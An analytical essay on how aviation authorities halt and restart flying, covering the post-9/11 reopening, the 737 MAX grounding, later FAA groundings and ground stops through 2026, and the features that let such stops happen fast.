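At 2:30 p.m. on September 11, the FAA announced that flights would not resume before noon the next day. The airlines had to wait until 11 a.m. on September 13, and even then they could use only airports that had passed an 11-point security check and reported this to the FAA. The first public list had 52 airports, and it grew to at least 200 within three hours.

The table shows the main steps. The later dates for private flying come from an FAA chronology, quoted on the pages *9/14/2001*, *9/19/2001* and *9/22/2001* of a September 11 reference site.

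| What resumed | When | Time since the landing order |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted flights, to finish their trips | September 12 | About a day |
| Airline flights between approved airports | September 13, 11 a.m. | 49 hours |
| Private flying on instruments, except near New York and Washington | September 14, 4 p.m. | Just over 3 days |
| Some private visual flying, away from major airports | Late on September 19 | More than 8 days |
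| Some visual flight training and sightseeing | September 22, 7 a.m. | Nearly 11 days |
| Airline flights at Reagan National Airport | Early October | More than 3 weeks |

Clearing the sky took two and a half hours, and restoring the first general airline service took about twenty times as long. Traffic then recovered slowly. About 250 commercial aircraft were flying by 4:30 p.m. on September 13, and airlines and cargo carriers had completed only 9,822 flights by the end of the next day. A week after the attacks, 60 percent of commercial flights had returned.

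Restarting took longer because it required many more decisions. The landing order applied to everyone, so controllers did not have to work out whether a particular plane was dangerous. To reopen, officials had to decide which airports, airlines and kinds of flying they now considered safe, and they could no longer rely on the old security rules. In Canada, a set of new security regulations usually took two years. Read's colleagues produced ten sets in two weeks, at about six hours per regulation. They spent some of that time debating whether a plastic steak knife was a weapon. In the United States, many FAA employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day for 45 days on the new security directives, the reopening and the investigations that followed.

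Officials also reversed some of their reopening decisions. On the morning of September 13, Mineta announced that private aircraft could fly again, then withdrew permission at about the time it was due to take effect, because the FBI and the CIA objected. Crop dusters returned on September 14, lost permission two days later over fears that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals, and regained it on September 18. FlightGlobal reported at the time that foreign airlines had to show they met the new security standards before they could return.

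Private flights under instrument rules, which controllers could track more easily, resumed before those under visual rules. The longer wait for visual flights was a severe restriction because 85 percent of private pilots could fly only under visual rules. About two weeks after the attacks, 41,000 private aircraft still could not fly freely, according to AOPA's *Boyer asks Congress to help free the GA 41,000*. They were at airports inside the restricted zones around major cities, and in New York and Washington private flying remained completely shut down. The association's president, Phil Boyer, pointed out that in the other 28 zones a pilot could take a lesson with an instructor but could not fly out alone under visual rules. This rule is hard to defend on security grounds, and it suggests that officials were lifting restrictions one category at a time with little chance to compare them.

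Washington's Reagan National Airport stayed closed to airlines for almost a month. Its approaches pass within a few miles of the White House and the Pentagon, so fighters would have had very little time to respond to an aircraft that turned off course.

### The cost and the airline rescue

The financial damage began almost immediately. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy, announced within 12 hours of the attacks that it was closing for good and laid off its remaining 1,700 employees. Continental cut its long-term schedule by 20 percent on September 15 and said it would lay off as many as 12,000 people, a fifth of its workforce. US Airways announced 11,000 layoffs two days later. Smaller businesses suffered as well. Organizers canceled air shows, including the Reno Air Races, whose cancellation cost the city about $40 million in related revenue.

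The airspace closure was only part of the reason for the cuts that Continental blamed on it. UPS and FedEx, which had also been unable to fly, said all their flights were operating again before the first weekend. Passenger airlines could fly at most of the same airports by then, but their traffic stayed far below normal. They faced slow new security checks and customers who were afraid to fly, and both would have hurt them even if the FAA had never ordered aircraft to land.

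House members introduced a $15 billion rescue bill two days after the attacks. On September 22 President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which offered airlines up to $5 billion in direct payments and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The payments covered losses from the government's ground stop and losses through the end of the year from the attacks themselves. No compensation scheme existed when Sliney gave the order, so the airlines obeyed it without knowing whether anyone would pay them back.

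## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, country by country

Ben Sliney could clear U.S. airspace with one order because every air traffic facility in the country took instructions from the Command Center. No one had that kind of authority over the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide. In March 2019, 59 airlines were flying 387 of the planes, and grounding them all took separate decisions by dozens of regulators and airlines.

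### Who can ground an aircraft model

An airliner comes under the authority of several countries at once. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head in 2019, said that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, require the country that certified a design to give every country that operates the aircraft the information needed to fly it safely. The United States certified the MAX. Several of the FAA's other statements on the MAX, collected with Elwell's remarks in FAA (2021), stress that each country decides for itself whether the aircraft may fly. Other regulators had usually followed the FAA on American designs, but only by custom.

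Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, each individual aircraft also has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country certifies that it is fit to fly. A regulator can therefore ground the aircraft on its own register even if the country where the model was designed considers it safe.

The treaty also recognizes every country's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a country can keep out foreign aircraft of a model it distrusts. India used both powers in March 2019. It first stopped its own airlines from flying the MAX, then barred every MAX from entering or crossing its airspace (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*).

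In the United States, the FAA can ground a model with an airworthiness directive or an emergency order of prohibition. An airworthiness directive is a rule that requires operators to correct an unsafe condition, for example by replacing a part or changing a procedure. The FAA normally publishes a draft and takes public comments before issuing a directive, but it can issue an emergency directive immediately. Directives work best when engineers know what is wrong and what operators should do about it.

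An emergency order requires less knowledge of the fault. The head of the FAA has to determine only that an emergency related to air safety exists and requires immediate action. The FAA grounded the MAX with such an order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The order cited similarities between the two crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", but it did not identify a defect.

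The order applied to US airlines wherever they flew, and to anyone flying a MAX in US territory. Airlines could get permits to move empty aircraft for storage or repair. A pilot who disobeyed faced a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of a license, and an airline could lose its right to operate. The order took effect at once, but anyone with a substantial interest could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

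### The first crash and the December estimate

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. on October 29, 2018, and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had added it because changes to the older 737 design made the MAX's nose tend to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. When a sensor measures too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

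MCAS relied on a single sensor. Investigators believed that on the Lion Air flight the sensor sent false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the crew fought it. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. A little over a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded crews how to respond when the stabilizer moves on its own. The agency also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, but allowed the MAX to keep flying in the meantime.

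The FAA then projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing never fixed MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force. The analysis, dated December 3, went to a review board in the agency's Seattle office on December 11. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the MAX crashes, pointed out that the projection meant a fatal accident every two years.

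That average makes the short-term risk look larger than the FAA probably thought it was. The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which works out to one crash per 9,600 combined years of service. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. In those seven months, a fleet of about 400 aircraft would accumulate some 230 years of service, with a roughly 2 percent chance of a crash. The figure could easily be twice as high, because not all 4,800 aircraft would be in service for the whole 30 years. Grounding the fleet would have eliminated this risk, but an official who trusted the estimate could see a case for waiting.

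The estimate was much too optimistic. It assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. In its guidance, the FAA expects a pilot to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

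It is unclear how many senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee who else had known of it. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency later in 2019, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided that the design must change.

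Bahrami defended the decision to keep the MAX flying, arguing that "pilots are part of the system". On February 14, 2019, he briefed two members of Congress on the Lion Air crash, which the FAA described to them as a "one-off". The same month, FAA staff in Seattle drafted a review of how the agency had certified MCAS. They found some assumptions that could be improved but no violation of the rules by Boeing.

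The software fix was also late. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take about six weeks, but it was still unfinished in March. FlightGlobal reported that the US government shutdown that winter had delayed it. In the meantime Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software.

### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on Sunday, March 10, 2019, and crashed six minutes later, at 8:44 a.m., killing all 157 people on board. The captain had reported problems and asked to return. The airline's chief executive soon spoke of "substantial" similarities to the Lion Air crash.

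China and Indonesia grounded the model on March 11. That evening the FAA told other regulators in a notice that the MAX was still certified as airworthy. It acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the two crashes, but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On March 12 Britain, France, Germany and others banned the aircraft, and the European Union's aviation agency extended the ban to all of Europe. Daniel Elwell, the acting FAA administrator, said that evening that the agency's review gave it "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada waited until March 13. President Trump announced the US grounding that afternoon, and the FAA confirmed it at 3 p.m.

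The table counts the hours from the crash, adjusted for time zones. A range covers the possible times on the date of the order.

| Local date and time | Decision | Hours after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | China grounds its airlines' aircraft | 10 to 34 |
| March 11, 6 p.m. | FAA notice leaves the MAX flying | 40 |
| March 12 | EU agency bans the MAX across Europe | 41 to 64 |
| March 12, 6:10 p.m. | FAA repeats that it sees no basis for a grounding | 64 |
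| March 13 | Canada bans the MAX | 70 to 85 |
| March 13, 3 p.m. | United States grounds the MAX | 85 |

The United States grounded the 737 MAX between 21 and 44 hours after the European agency did, and at least two days after China. This was 136 days after the Lion Air crash.

Most MAX flights had already stopped by the time of the US order. Aviation Today's *Worldwide Bans Ground 737 MAX After U.S., Boeing Cave* cited figures from Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, showing 1,257 flights on the day of the crash and 111 scheduled for March 13, a drop of 91 percent. The second figure may be too low, because about 63 aircraft were still in use and would have made about 200 flights at the fleet's normal rate of a little over three a day each. That would still be a drop of 84 percent.

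Airspace bans helped the grounding spread, because an airline gets little use from an aircraft that cannot land at its destinations. Sunwing, a Canadian airline, parked its four aircraft before Canada acted. It cited commercial reasons "unrelated to safety", including that some of the countries it served had closed their airspace to the model. The bans by Singapore and the United Arab Emirates closed two major transit hubs to the MAX. Some bans caused little disruption in the countries that imposed them. New Zealand's affected only Fiji Airways, and Vietnam's VietJet had ordered 200 of the aircraft but was not yet flying any.

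The small size of the fleet also made the decision easier. According to FlightGlobal, the MAX made up about 3 percent of the aircraft at American, Southwest and United, the three US airlines that flew it. An investment bank expected these airlines to fill the gaps with older 737s. Airlines such as Norwegian, where the MAX was 14 percent of the narrowbody fleet, had more trouble. Airlines had ordered thousands more MAX jets, and a grounding after their delivery would have been far more disruptive.

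Regulators gave aircraft time to reach a sensible place to park. India set a deadline of 4 p.m. so that foreign aircraft could go home and Indian ones could reach a maintenance base. The United States allowed any MAX in the air to continue to its "soonest planned landing" but not to take off again, so the grounding there took at most the length of one flight. Letting flights finish was reasonable because both crashes had happened within about 13 minutes of takeoff, and an aircraft at cruising altitude had already passed that stage of flight. On September 11, by contrast, any aircraft might have had a hijacker on board, and the danger lasted until it landed.

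### Why the United States was late

There is good evidence that FAA officials were waiting for data, as they said. The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed their emails from March 10 to 13 for a 2023 report. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes the report's finding that the FAA received preliminary flight data on March 11 but could not properly compare it with the more detailed data from the Lion Air crash. Early information about the aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS might not be involved.

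Several FAA engineers in Seattle recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked alike, The Independent reported. One of them drafted a risk analysis on March 12, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. The engineer estimated the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said the draft suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed. Because detailed flight data was missing, the engineer never finished the draft and managers did not review it.

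AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding* describes this as senior officials overriding their staff. "Overruled" is probably too strong for the draft analysis, which never went through management review. But the inspector general did find that officials at headquarters and in Seattle "opted not to" ground the aircraft, though the engineers urged it. The FAA's demand for data worked against a grounding in two ways, since managers wanted better data before they would act, and without it the engineers could not complete the analysis that might have persuaded them.

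The European agency usually followed the FAA and had no better evidence, but it said it was acting out of an abundance of caution. The 737 MAX was a new aircraft that had crashed twice in five months for reasons no one could yet explain. The European agency thought a regulator should ground such an aircraft until a common fault could be ruled out, while the FAA kept it flying until there was evidence of one.

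The engineer's draft allows a rough estimate of the risk the FAA took by waiting. A 25 percent chance in 60 days is about half a percent per day for the worldwide fleet. US airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft, so each extra day of US flying carried a risk of around one in a thousand. At the same rate per aircraft, the three months between the December review and the second crash carried a risk of about 30 percent. The draft was preliminary, and the engineer already knew about the second crash, but the FAA's most dangerous delay was almost certainly the one before March 10.

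New evidence arrived on March 13, as the FAA claimed. The agency relied on satellite tracking of the aircraft's path and on wreckage from the site. It could not yet have had data from the flight recorders. Ethiopia and the United States had disagreed about where to send them, and French investigators were not due to start work on them until March 15.

Bahrami told the House committee's staff that on the morning of March 13 he joined an urgent call with Boeing, whose staff showed him the flight paths of both aircraft laid over each other. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found a flap actuator in the retracted position. Flaps extend from a wing to give extra lift at low speed, and MCAS operates only when they are retracted. This finding removed what was presumably the main reason for thinking that MCAS was not involved. Bahrami said he went straight to Elwell's office and told him,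 "we need to ground the fleet".

This account fits the emails that the inspector general reviewed, but political pressure was rising at the same time. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* records that two flight attendants' unions and senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Elizabeth Warren wanted the aircraft grounded. The president also announced the decision before the FAA did. The new data gave Elwell a technical reason to change his position just as that position was becoming hard to defend, so it is difficult to know whether he would have acted that day on the data alone.

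Critics of the FAA blame its closeness to Boeing. Bahrami had worked for McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, and between two periods at the FAA he was a vice president of the aerospace industry's trade association. He told House committee staff that he did not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes. The committee found emails from January 2019 in which a Boeing vice president asked to talk to him about Lion Air and the two scheduled a call. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also phoned Trump on March 12 to defend the aircraft.

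None of this shows that Boeing delayed the order in March. Bahrami had not been at the FAA for most of the MAX's certification, and Boeing itself brought him the evidence on March 13. He recommended a grounding as soon as he saw it. The committee's account is also partisan to some degree. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) acknowledges that staff of the Democratic majority wrote it. The FAA also had support from pilots' unions, which had no obvious reason to protect Boeing at the risk of their members' lives. Union leaders at Southwest and United expressed confidence in the aircraft, and the union at American, though angry with Boeing for concealing MCAS, said its pilots could handle a failure.

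The FAA's closeness to Boeing better explains the earlier delay. The FAA lets manufacturers carry out part of the certification work on its behalf. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* summarizes a separate report on this system by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG). Among other problems, the OIG found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and weak oversight of the work delegated to Boeing. FAA officials who set training requirements for pilots did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had given MCAS much more power in 2016. Because the FAA depended on Boeing to understand the software, it was badly placed in December to judge the danger.

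China had a strong safety reason to act fast, because its airlines flew 97 of the aircraft, a quarter of the world total and more than US airlines had. A grounding therefore cost China more, at least at first, than it would have cost the United States. Some people still doubted China's motives. FlightGlobal wrote that at first observers could still "put it down to politics, maybe". Chad Ohlandt, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Palazzo and Whitley that China wanted its regulator to have the same standing as the FAA, which may well be true. Britain and Australia, both close American allies, made the same decision a day after China.

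The comparison with China also counts against the idea that the FAA hesitated mainly to spare US airlines disruption, because Chinese airlines faced more of it. The United States had one interest that China lacked, because Boeing is an American company. That interest doesn't always prevent a fast grounding. The FAA said it grounded 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft "within hours" of an incident over Portland in January 2024.

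### Twenty months to return

The FAA lifted its grounding order on November 18, 2020, 616 days after issuing it. Boeing had expected to finish its software change within weeks of the grounding, but in June 2019 the FAA found another risk that Boeing had to address. Boeing then proposed a new software design that used both of the aircraft's flight control computers at the same time.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), reviewers identified seven safety issues that contributed to the two crashes. Engineers tested how the new software behaved when components failed, and crews from four airlines took part in pilot workload tests in December 2019. The FAA audited the software twice and flew certification tests over three days in the summer of 2020. It also invited public comments on the design changes and pilot training. Dickson, a pilot himself, took the new training and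 flew the aircraft for two hours in September.

Inspections during the grounding found problems unrelated to MCAS. Some electrical wires ran too close together and could have caused a pilot to lose control of the stabilizer. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. The House committee saw these problems as further evidence of weak oversight. They also show why a grounding can last much longer than the original fault would require, because a regulator that no longer trusts an aircraft's certification has reason to check everything else.

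Outside experts took part throughout. One panel included specialists from NASA and the US Air Force, and another had members from nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's and Indonesia's. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and Europe helped the FAA set the training requirements. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, Boeing was still affecting the evidence about pilot reactions, on which the December 2018 estimate had depended.

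Before a US airline could carry passengers in the MAX again, it had to install the new software, separate the wiring, do maintenance on the parked aircraft, and get FAA approval for its revised pilot training, which now included time in a simulator. Boeing had long resisted simulator training, and had promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. As late as January 2019, Boeing had proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only from written material.

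FAA inspectors also had to examine in person every MAX built since the grounding, a job the agency could otherwise have left to Boeing. The FAA's decision to let the MAX fly again applied only to US airlines and US-registered aircraft. Every other country that had banned the plane had to make its own decision.

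## Other aircraft groundings and airspace closures

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 85 hours after the model's second crash, later than most other major regulators. It took about as long to ground a different aircraft in November 2025, although the fault was much easier to see and the manufacturer wanted the planes grounded.

### The MD-11 and the 737-9

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11, a three-engine cargo jet, crashed as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. Its left engine had broken away from the wing, along with the pylon that attached it. The crash killed at least 14 people, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*.

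UPS and FedEx stopped flying the MD-11 before the FAA acted, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025). Boeing had also recommended a grounding, and the FAA made it mandatory, according to Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*. The FAA issued its emergency airworthiness directive on Saturday, November 8.

Under the FAA's directive, no MD-11 could fly until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs, using a method the agency approved. The FAA could therefore ban the flights first and settle the inspection details afterward. It sent the directive directly to every US owner and operator it knew of, and the ban applied to them as soon as they were notified. The directive appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, six days later. By November 24, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*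 (2025) had replaced the first directive with one that covered more models.

The table compares this grounding with the 2019 one and with the FAA's grounding of the 737-9 in January 2024. The agency issued that order after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, failed on an Alaska Airlines flight. The MD-11 range allows for any time of day on the two dates.

| Grounding | What had happened | From the first accident to the FAA's order | From the latest accident to the order | Aircraft |
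|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | Two crashes with no confirmed common cause | 136 days | 85 hours | 74 at US airlines |
| 737-9, January 2024 | One door plug failure | "Within hours", according to the FAA | The same | 171 |
| MD-11, November 2025 | One crash after an engine came off | 72 to 120 hours | The same | 28 at FedEx, plus those of UPS and others |

The FAA grounded the MD-11 after one crash but the MAX only after two. Anyone examining the wreckage at Louisville could tell that an engine had come off, whereas MCAS left its traces mainly in flight data. This difference in visibility explains the FAA's failure to ground the MAX after the first crash much better than it explains the delay after the second. After the second MAX crash, the agency moved about as fast as it later did with the MD-11, so an obvious fault does not guarantee an order within a day.

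When the FAA grounded the MD-11, investigators knew that the engine and pylon had separated but were still trying to find out how. In its directive, the FAA said only that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design. According to Broderick, the grounding gave investigators time to identify plausible safety issues while removing the risk of a similar accident. European regulators had reasoned similarly about the MAX in 2019.

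The number of aircraft is a weaker explanation for the FAA's speed. The MD-11 made up a small share of the UPS and FedEx fleets and carried only cargo for them, so grounding it cost little by airline standards. Yet the FAA took longer to ground it than the 737-9, which carried passengers. The 171 aircraft the FAA grounded in 2024 were more than twice as many as US airlines had to park in 2019, though the 171 may have included some foreign planes. But all three groundings were small compared with the whole US fleet, so they are weak evidence of how fast the FAA would ground a model that airlines could not easily replace.

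Two other differences probably mattered more. The first is that Boeing recommended the grounding in 2025, whereas in 2019 its chief executive phoned the president to defend the aircraft. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer for technical knowledge can act more easily when the manufacturer agrees, although Boeing might also have resisted in 2025 if the fault had been less obvious.

The second is whether airlines were still flying the aircraft. UPS and FedEx had already parked their MD-11s when the FAA acted, so its order changed little for them, and the agency could take longer without exposing their crews to another crash. In 2019 the US airlines kept flying the MAX until the government stopped them, so a delay of about the same length carried much more risk.

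The debate over returning the MD-11 to service was again separate from the decision to ground it, and longer. On April 24, 2026, more than five months after the crash, McGarvey (2026), a member of Congress, urged the FAA to ground the model permanently.

### The deleted files of January 2023

Both nationwide ground stops since September 11 came from failures in systems the FAA relied on, not from problems with the aircraft. The first began after the computer system that distributes NOTAMs to pilots stopped processing updates at 3:28 p.m. Eastern time on January 10, 2023. A contractor had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize the main database with its backup.

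The Command Center issued its first advisory about the problem at 7:47 that evening. The FAA did not stop departures until 7:30 the next morning, 16 hours after the failure, so the decision took far longer than it had on September 11. The FAA presumably hoped to repair the system overnight, while traffic was light, and ran out of time when the morning flights were due to leave.

By then the concern was whether pilots could trust the system's information. The FAA said it needed the stop to "validate the integrity" of flight and safety information, according to the Sioux City Journal's *Safety system outage ends; issue delayed flights at Omaha's Eppley Airfield*. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg announced that the system was fully restored and the stop would end immediately.

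The stop lasted about 90 minutes, and the episode delayed more than 10,000 flights. Some delays were longer than the stop. At Lincoln, Nebraska, a United flight to Denver scheduled for 6 a.m. local time left at 8:23, and one to Houston scheduled for 6:24 left at 8:26. After the FAA released waiting aircraft, airlines still had to get them departed and could add delays to sort out their schedules.

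Some airlines may not have needed to stop. Delta had a working backup for the FAA's system, but its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said Delta chose not to use it "out of deference to the FAA". An exception for airlines with a reliable backup would have kept some passengers moving. But the FAA would first have had to check each backup and tell controllers which flights could leave, and the stop lasted only an hour and a half. Like the landing order, the stop was simpler because it applied to everyone, but it also held some flights that could probably have left safely.

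The FAA publicly explained the deleted files on January 19, eight days after the stop. It could end the stop much sooner because it only had to know that the system was working again.

### The router failure of November 2026

The ground stop of November 13, 2026 was more costly, and officials had a stronger reason for it. The failure was in the network that carries controllers' radio and radar signals. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was replacing an old copper telephone connection with fiber at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, an L3Harris technician had failed to install a router there in October and returned on November 13 to try again.

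The network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed its older equipment. The FAA said the trouble affected 17 of the 22 regional centers and spread to several approach controls, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the intermittent loss of contact "a risk that we're unwilling to tolerate". The Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) quotes Duffy and reports that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

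The decision was quick, taking 24 minutes, or 18 if the instability began at 3:36 p.m., as Duffy said. Ending the stop depended on finding the source of the flood. The network stabilized after L3Harris cut off the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had been replaced about three weeks earlier. Duffy later said the stop could have been shorter if the contractor had spotted the problem sooner.

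Duffy's explanation of the ground stop changed. On the evening of the stop he blamed 1980s copper lines, said that no newly upgraded technology was involved, and asked Congress for another $50 billion to modernize the system. On December 2 he told senators that an incorrectly configured router and poor network monitoring had caused it, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, because the FAA had distinguished the router replacement, which it considered routine maintenance, from its modernization program. But anyone relying on the first statement would have looked for the fault in the wrong equipment.

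The companies and officials involved still disagreed about the cause weeks later. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford blamed a bad installation combined with a flaw in a fiber line. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Although the government could stop the country's air traffic in minutes, it depended on a contractor to find out why the stop had been needed. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that Duffy said he could not get the network logs because L3Harris owned them, and that his department asked its inspector general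 to investigate the company.

The effects of the stop lasted all weekend. Operators canceled about 12,462 flights on the first day, by the FAA's count, and more than 18,000 over three days. The FAA allowed airborne flights to continue, but many did not reach their destinations. The analytics firm Cirium counted 827 diversions by 7:05 p.m., and 670 of those aircraft returned to their departure airports, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Aircraft and crews were then in the wrong places for the next day's schedule. By 6 a.m. on Saturday, airlines had canceled another 3,374 flights.

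The FAA cautioned that some of the cancellations had causes other than the order, and controllers with failing radios could not have handled normal traffic even without it. Duffy's department counted more than 1.5 million disrupted passengers. Cirium had estimated that about the same number were booked to leave after 4 p.m. that day, so the department's figure may include people who still traveled.

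A rough calculation can help judge when a stop like this is worthwhile. Suppose that 1.5 million people each lost a day, and that being stranded for a day is a tenth as bad as losing a day of life. The harm from the stop was then equivalent to losing about 410 years of life. A crash that kills 170 people with an average of 40 years left to live takes away 6,800 years. On these assumptions, the stop was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a crash by at least 6 percentage points. The real threshold was probably much lower, since the outage alone would have stranded many of the same people, but officials still have to weigh the harm a nationwide stop does.

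### El Paso, February 2026

The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, because of a dispute between government agencies. Customs and Border Protection was using an experimental laser weapon, on loan from the military, against what it believed were drug cartels' drones. One target, shot down on February 9, turned out to be a party balloon. The FAA was not convinced the laser was safe for civil aircraft, according to unnamed officials cited by the Associated Press and The New York Times.

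On the night of February 10, the FAA announced a ten-day ban on civilian flying within ten nautical miles of a navigation beacon in El Paso, up to 17,999 feet. The ban took effect at 11:30 p.m. and closed the city's main commercial airport. It had no exception for air ambulances. The FAA warned that the government might use deadly force against aircraft that posed an imminent threat, but gave no reason for the ban beyond "special security reasons". It lifted the closure at 7 the next morning.

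The administration said that Bedford had acted without consulting the White House or the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Internal FAA emails reviewed by The New York Times make this hard to believe about the two departments. An FAA lawyer had warned senior officials at the Defense Department and CBP for several days that the agency would close the airspace unless the laser tests stopped. The Defense Department replied that the tests would continue.

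The FAA could not order the military to stop using the laser, but it could order aircraft out of the area. It therefore stopped the flights that the laser might endanger and left the laser in place. If the laser was unsafe, the closure protected passengers, and it may also have put pressure on the other departments. But it burdened the airport, the airlines and the city, which had no part in the disagreement.

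The closure led airlines to cancel only seven arrivals and seven departures, fewer than a busy airport can lose to a thunderstorm. The more serious harm was to medical flights, several of which had to take other routes. Controllers had let such flights through on September 11, and the FAA did so again in November 2026. The mayor, Renard Johnson, complained that no one had coordinated with the city, the airport or the hospitals. The FAA had been threatening the closure for days, so it had time to call the hospitals, which would have taken minutes.

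When the FAA lifted the ban, it said that cartel drones had entered the airspace and that the threat was over. Senators and local officials questioned this, and no one independently confirmed that there had been any drones. A second closure, over about 2,000 square miles of southern New Mexico, began the same night and lasted until February 13, and the FAA never explained it. Pilots obey an emergency order before they can check the reasons for it, so an agency that gives a doubtful reason once may meet more resistance the next time.

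Coordination did not improve quickly. On February 26, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that belonged to CBP, which had not told them it was flying there. The FAA closed that airspace too, but this time it allowed medical and rescue flights with permission from air traffic control.

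## The features that let aviation stop within hours

In November 2026 the FAA halted airline departures nationwide within minutes of giving the order, but in 2019 it took 85 hours to ground the 737 MAX. Controllers had nearly the same power over the aircraft both times. Eight features of civil aviation explain most of why the fast stops were fast, and the MAX grounding lacked two of them.

### What the stops depended on

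Every airline flight needs a clearance, so controllers could stop departures by withholding clearances. A crew that hasn't heard about the stop still waits at the gate. If airline pilots could leave whenever they liked, as drivers do, the FAA would have had to reach each crew before takeoff and persuade it to stay.

Controllers can also see most aircraft on radar and talk to their pilots, which matters mainly for landing aircraft already in the air. Without radio contact, most crews on September 11 would have flown on to their destinations, unaware that anything was wrong. Without radar, controllers could hardly have rerouted more than 1,100 flights in 15 minutes and kept them apart, and no one could have confirmed when the sky was empty. The FAA had been planning to retire some of its long-range radars to save money. At the 9/11 Commission's June 2004 hearing, Commission member Jamie Gorelick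 suggested that this would have left controllers unable to see aircraft with their transponders off. Monte Belger, the FAA's former acting deputy head, replied that the plan mainly covered radars in remote areas whose coverage overlapped with others.

One office, the Command Center, can reach every control facility. On September 11 its staff opened a conference call that, according to Ben Sliney, kept air traffic facilities across the country informed. The 2026 ground stop order was a few sentences long and included the words "all airports are ground stopped" (ABC News, *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Without a national center in 2001, the 22 regional centers would have had to decide one by one, and Indianapolis would probably have stopped its traffic at least a quarter of an hour after Boston. The stop would have spread much as the 737 MAX bans did, with flights from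 open regions still heading for closed ones.

Sliney could order the ground stop without asking anyone. If he had needed permission, he would have had to wait for executives who were still discussing it when he acted. Commission member John Lehman complained that matters sent up to FAA headquarters that morning "seemed to fall into a black hole".

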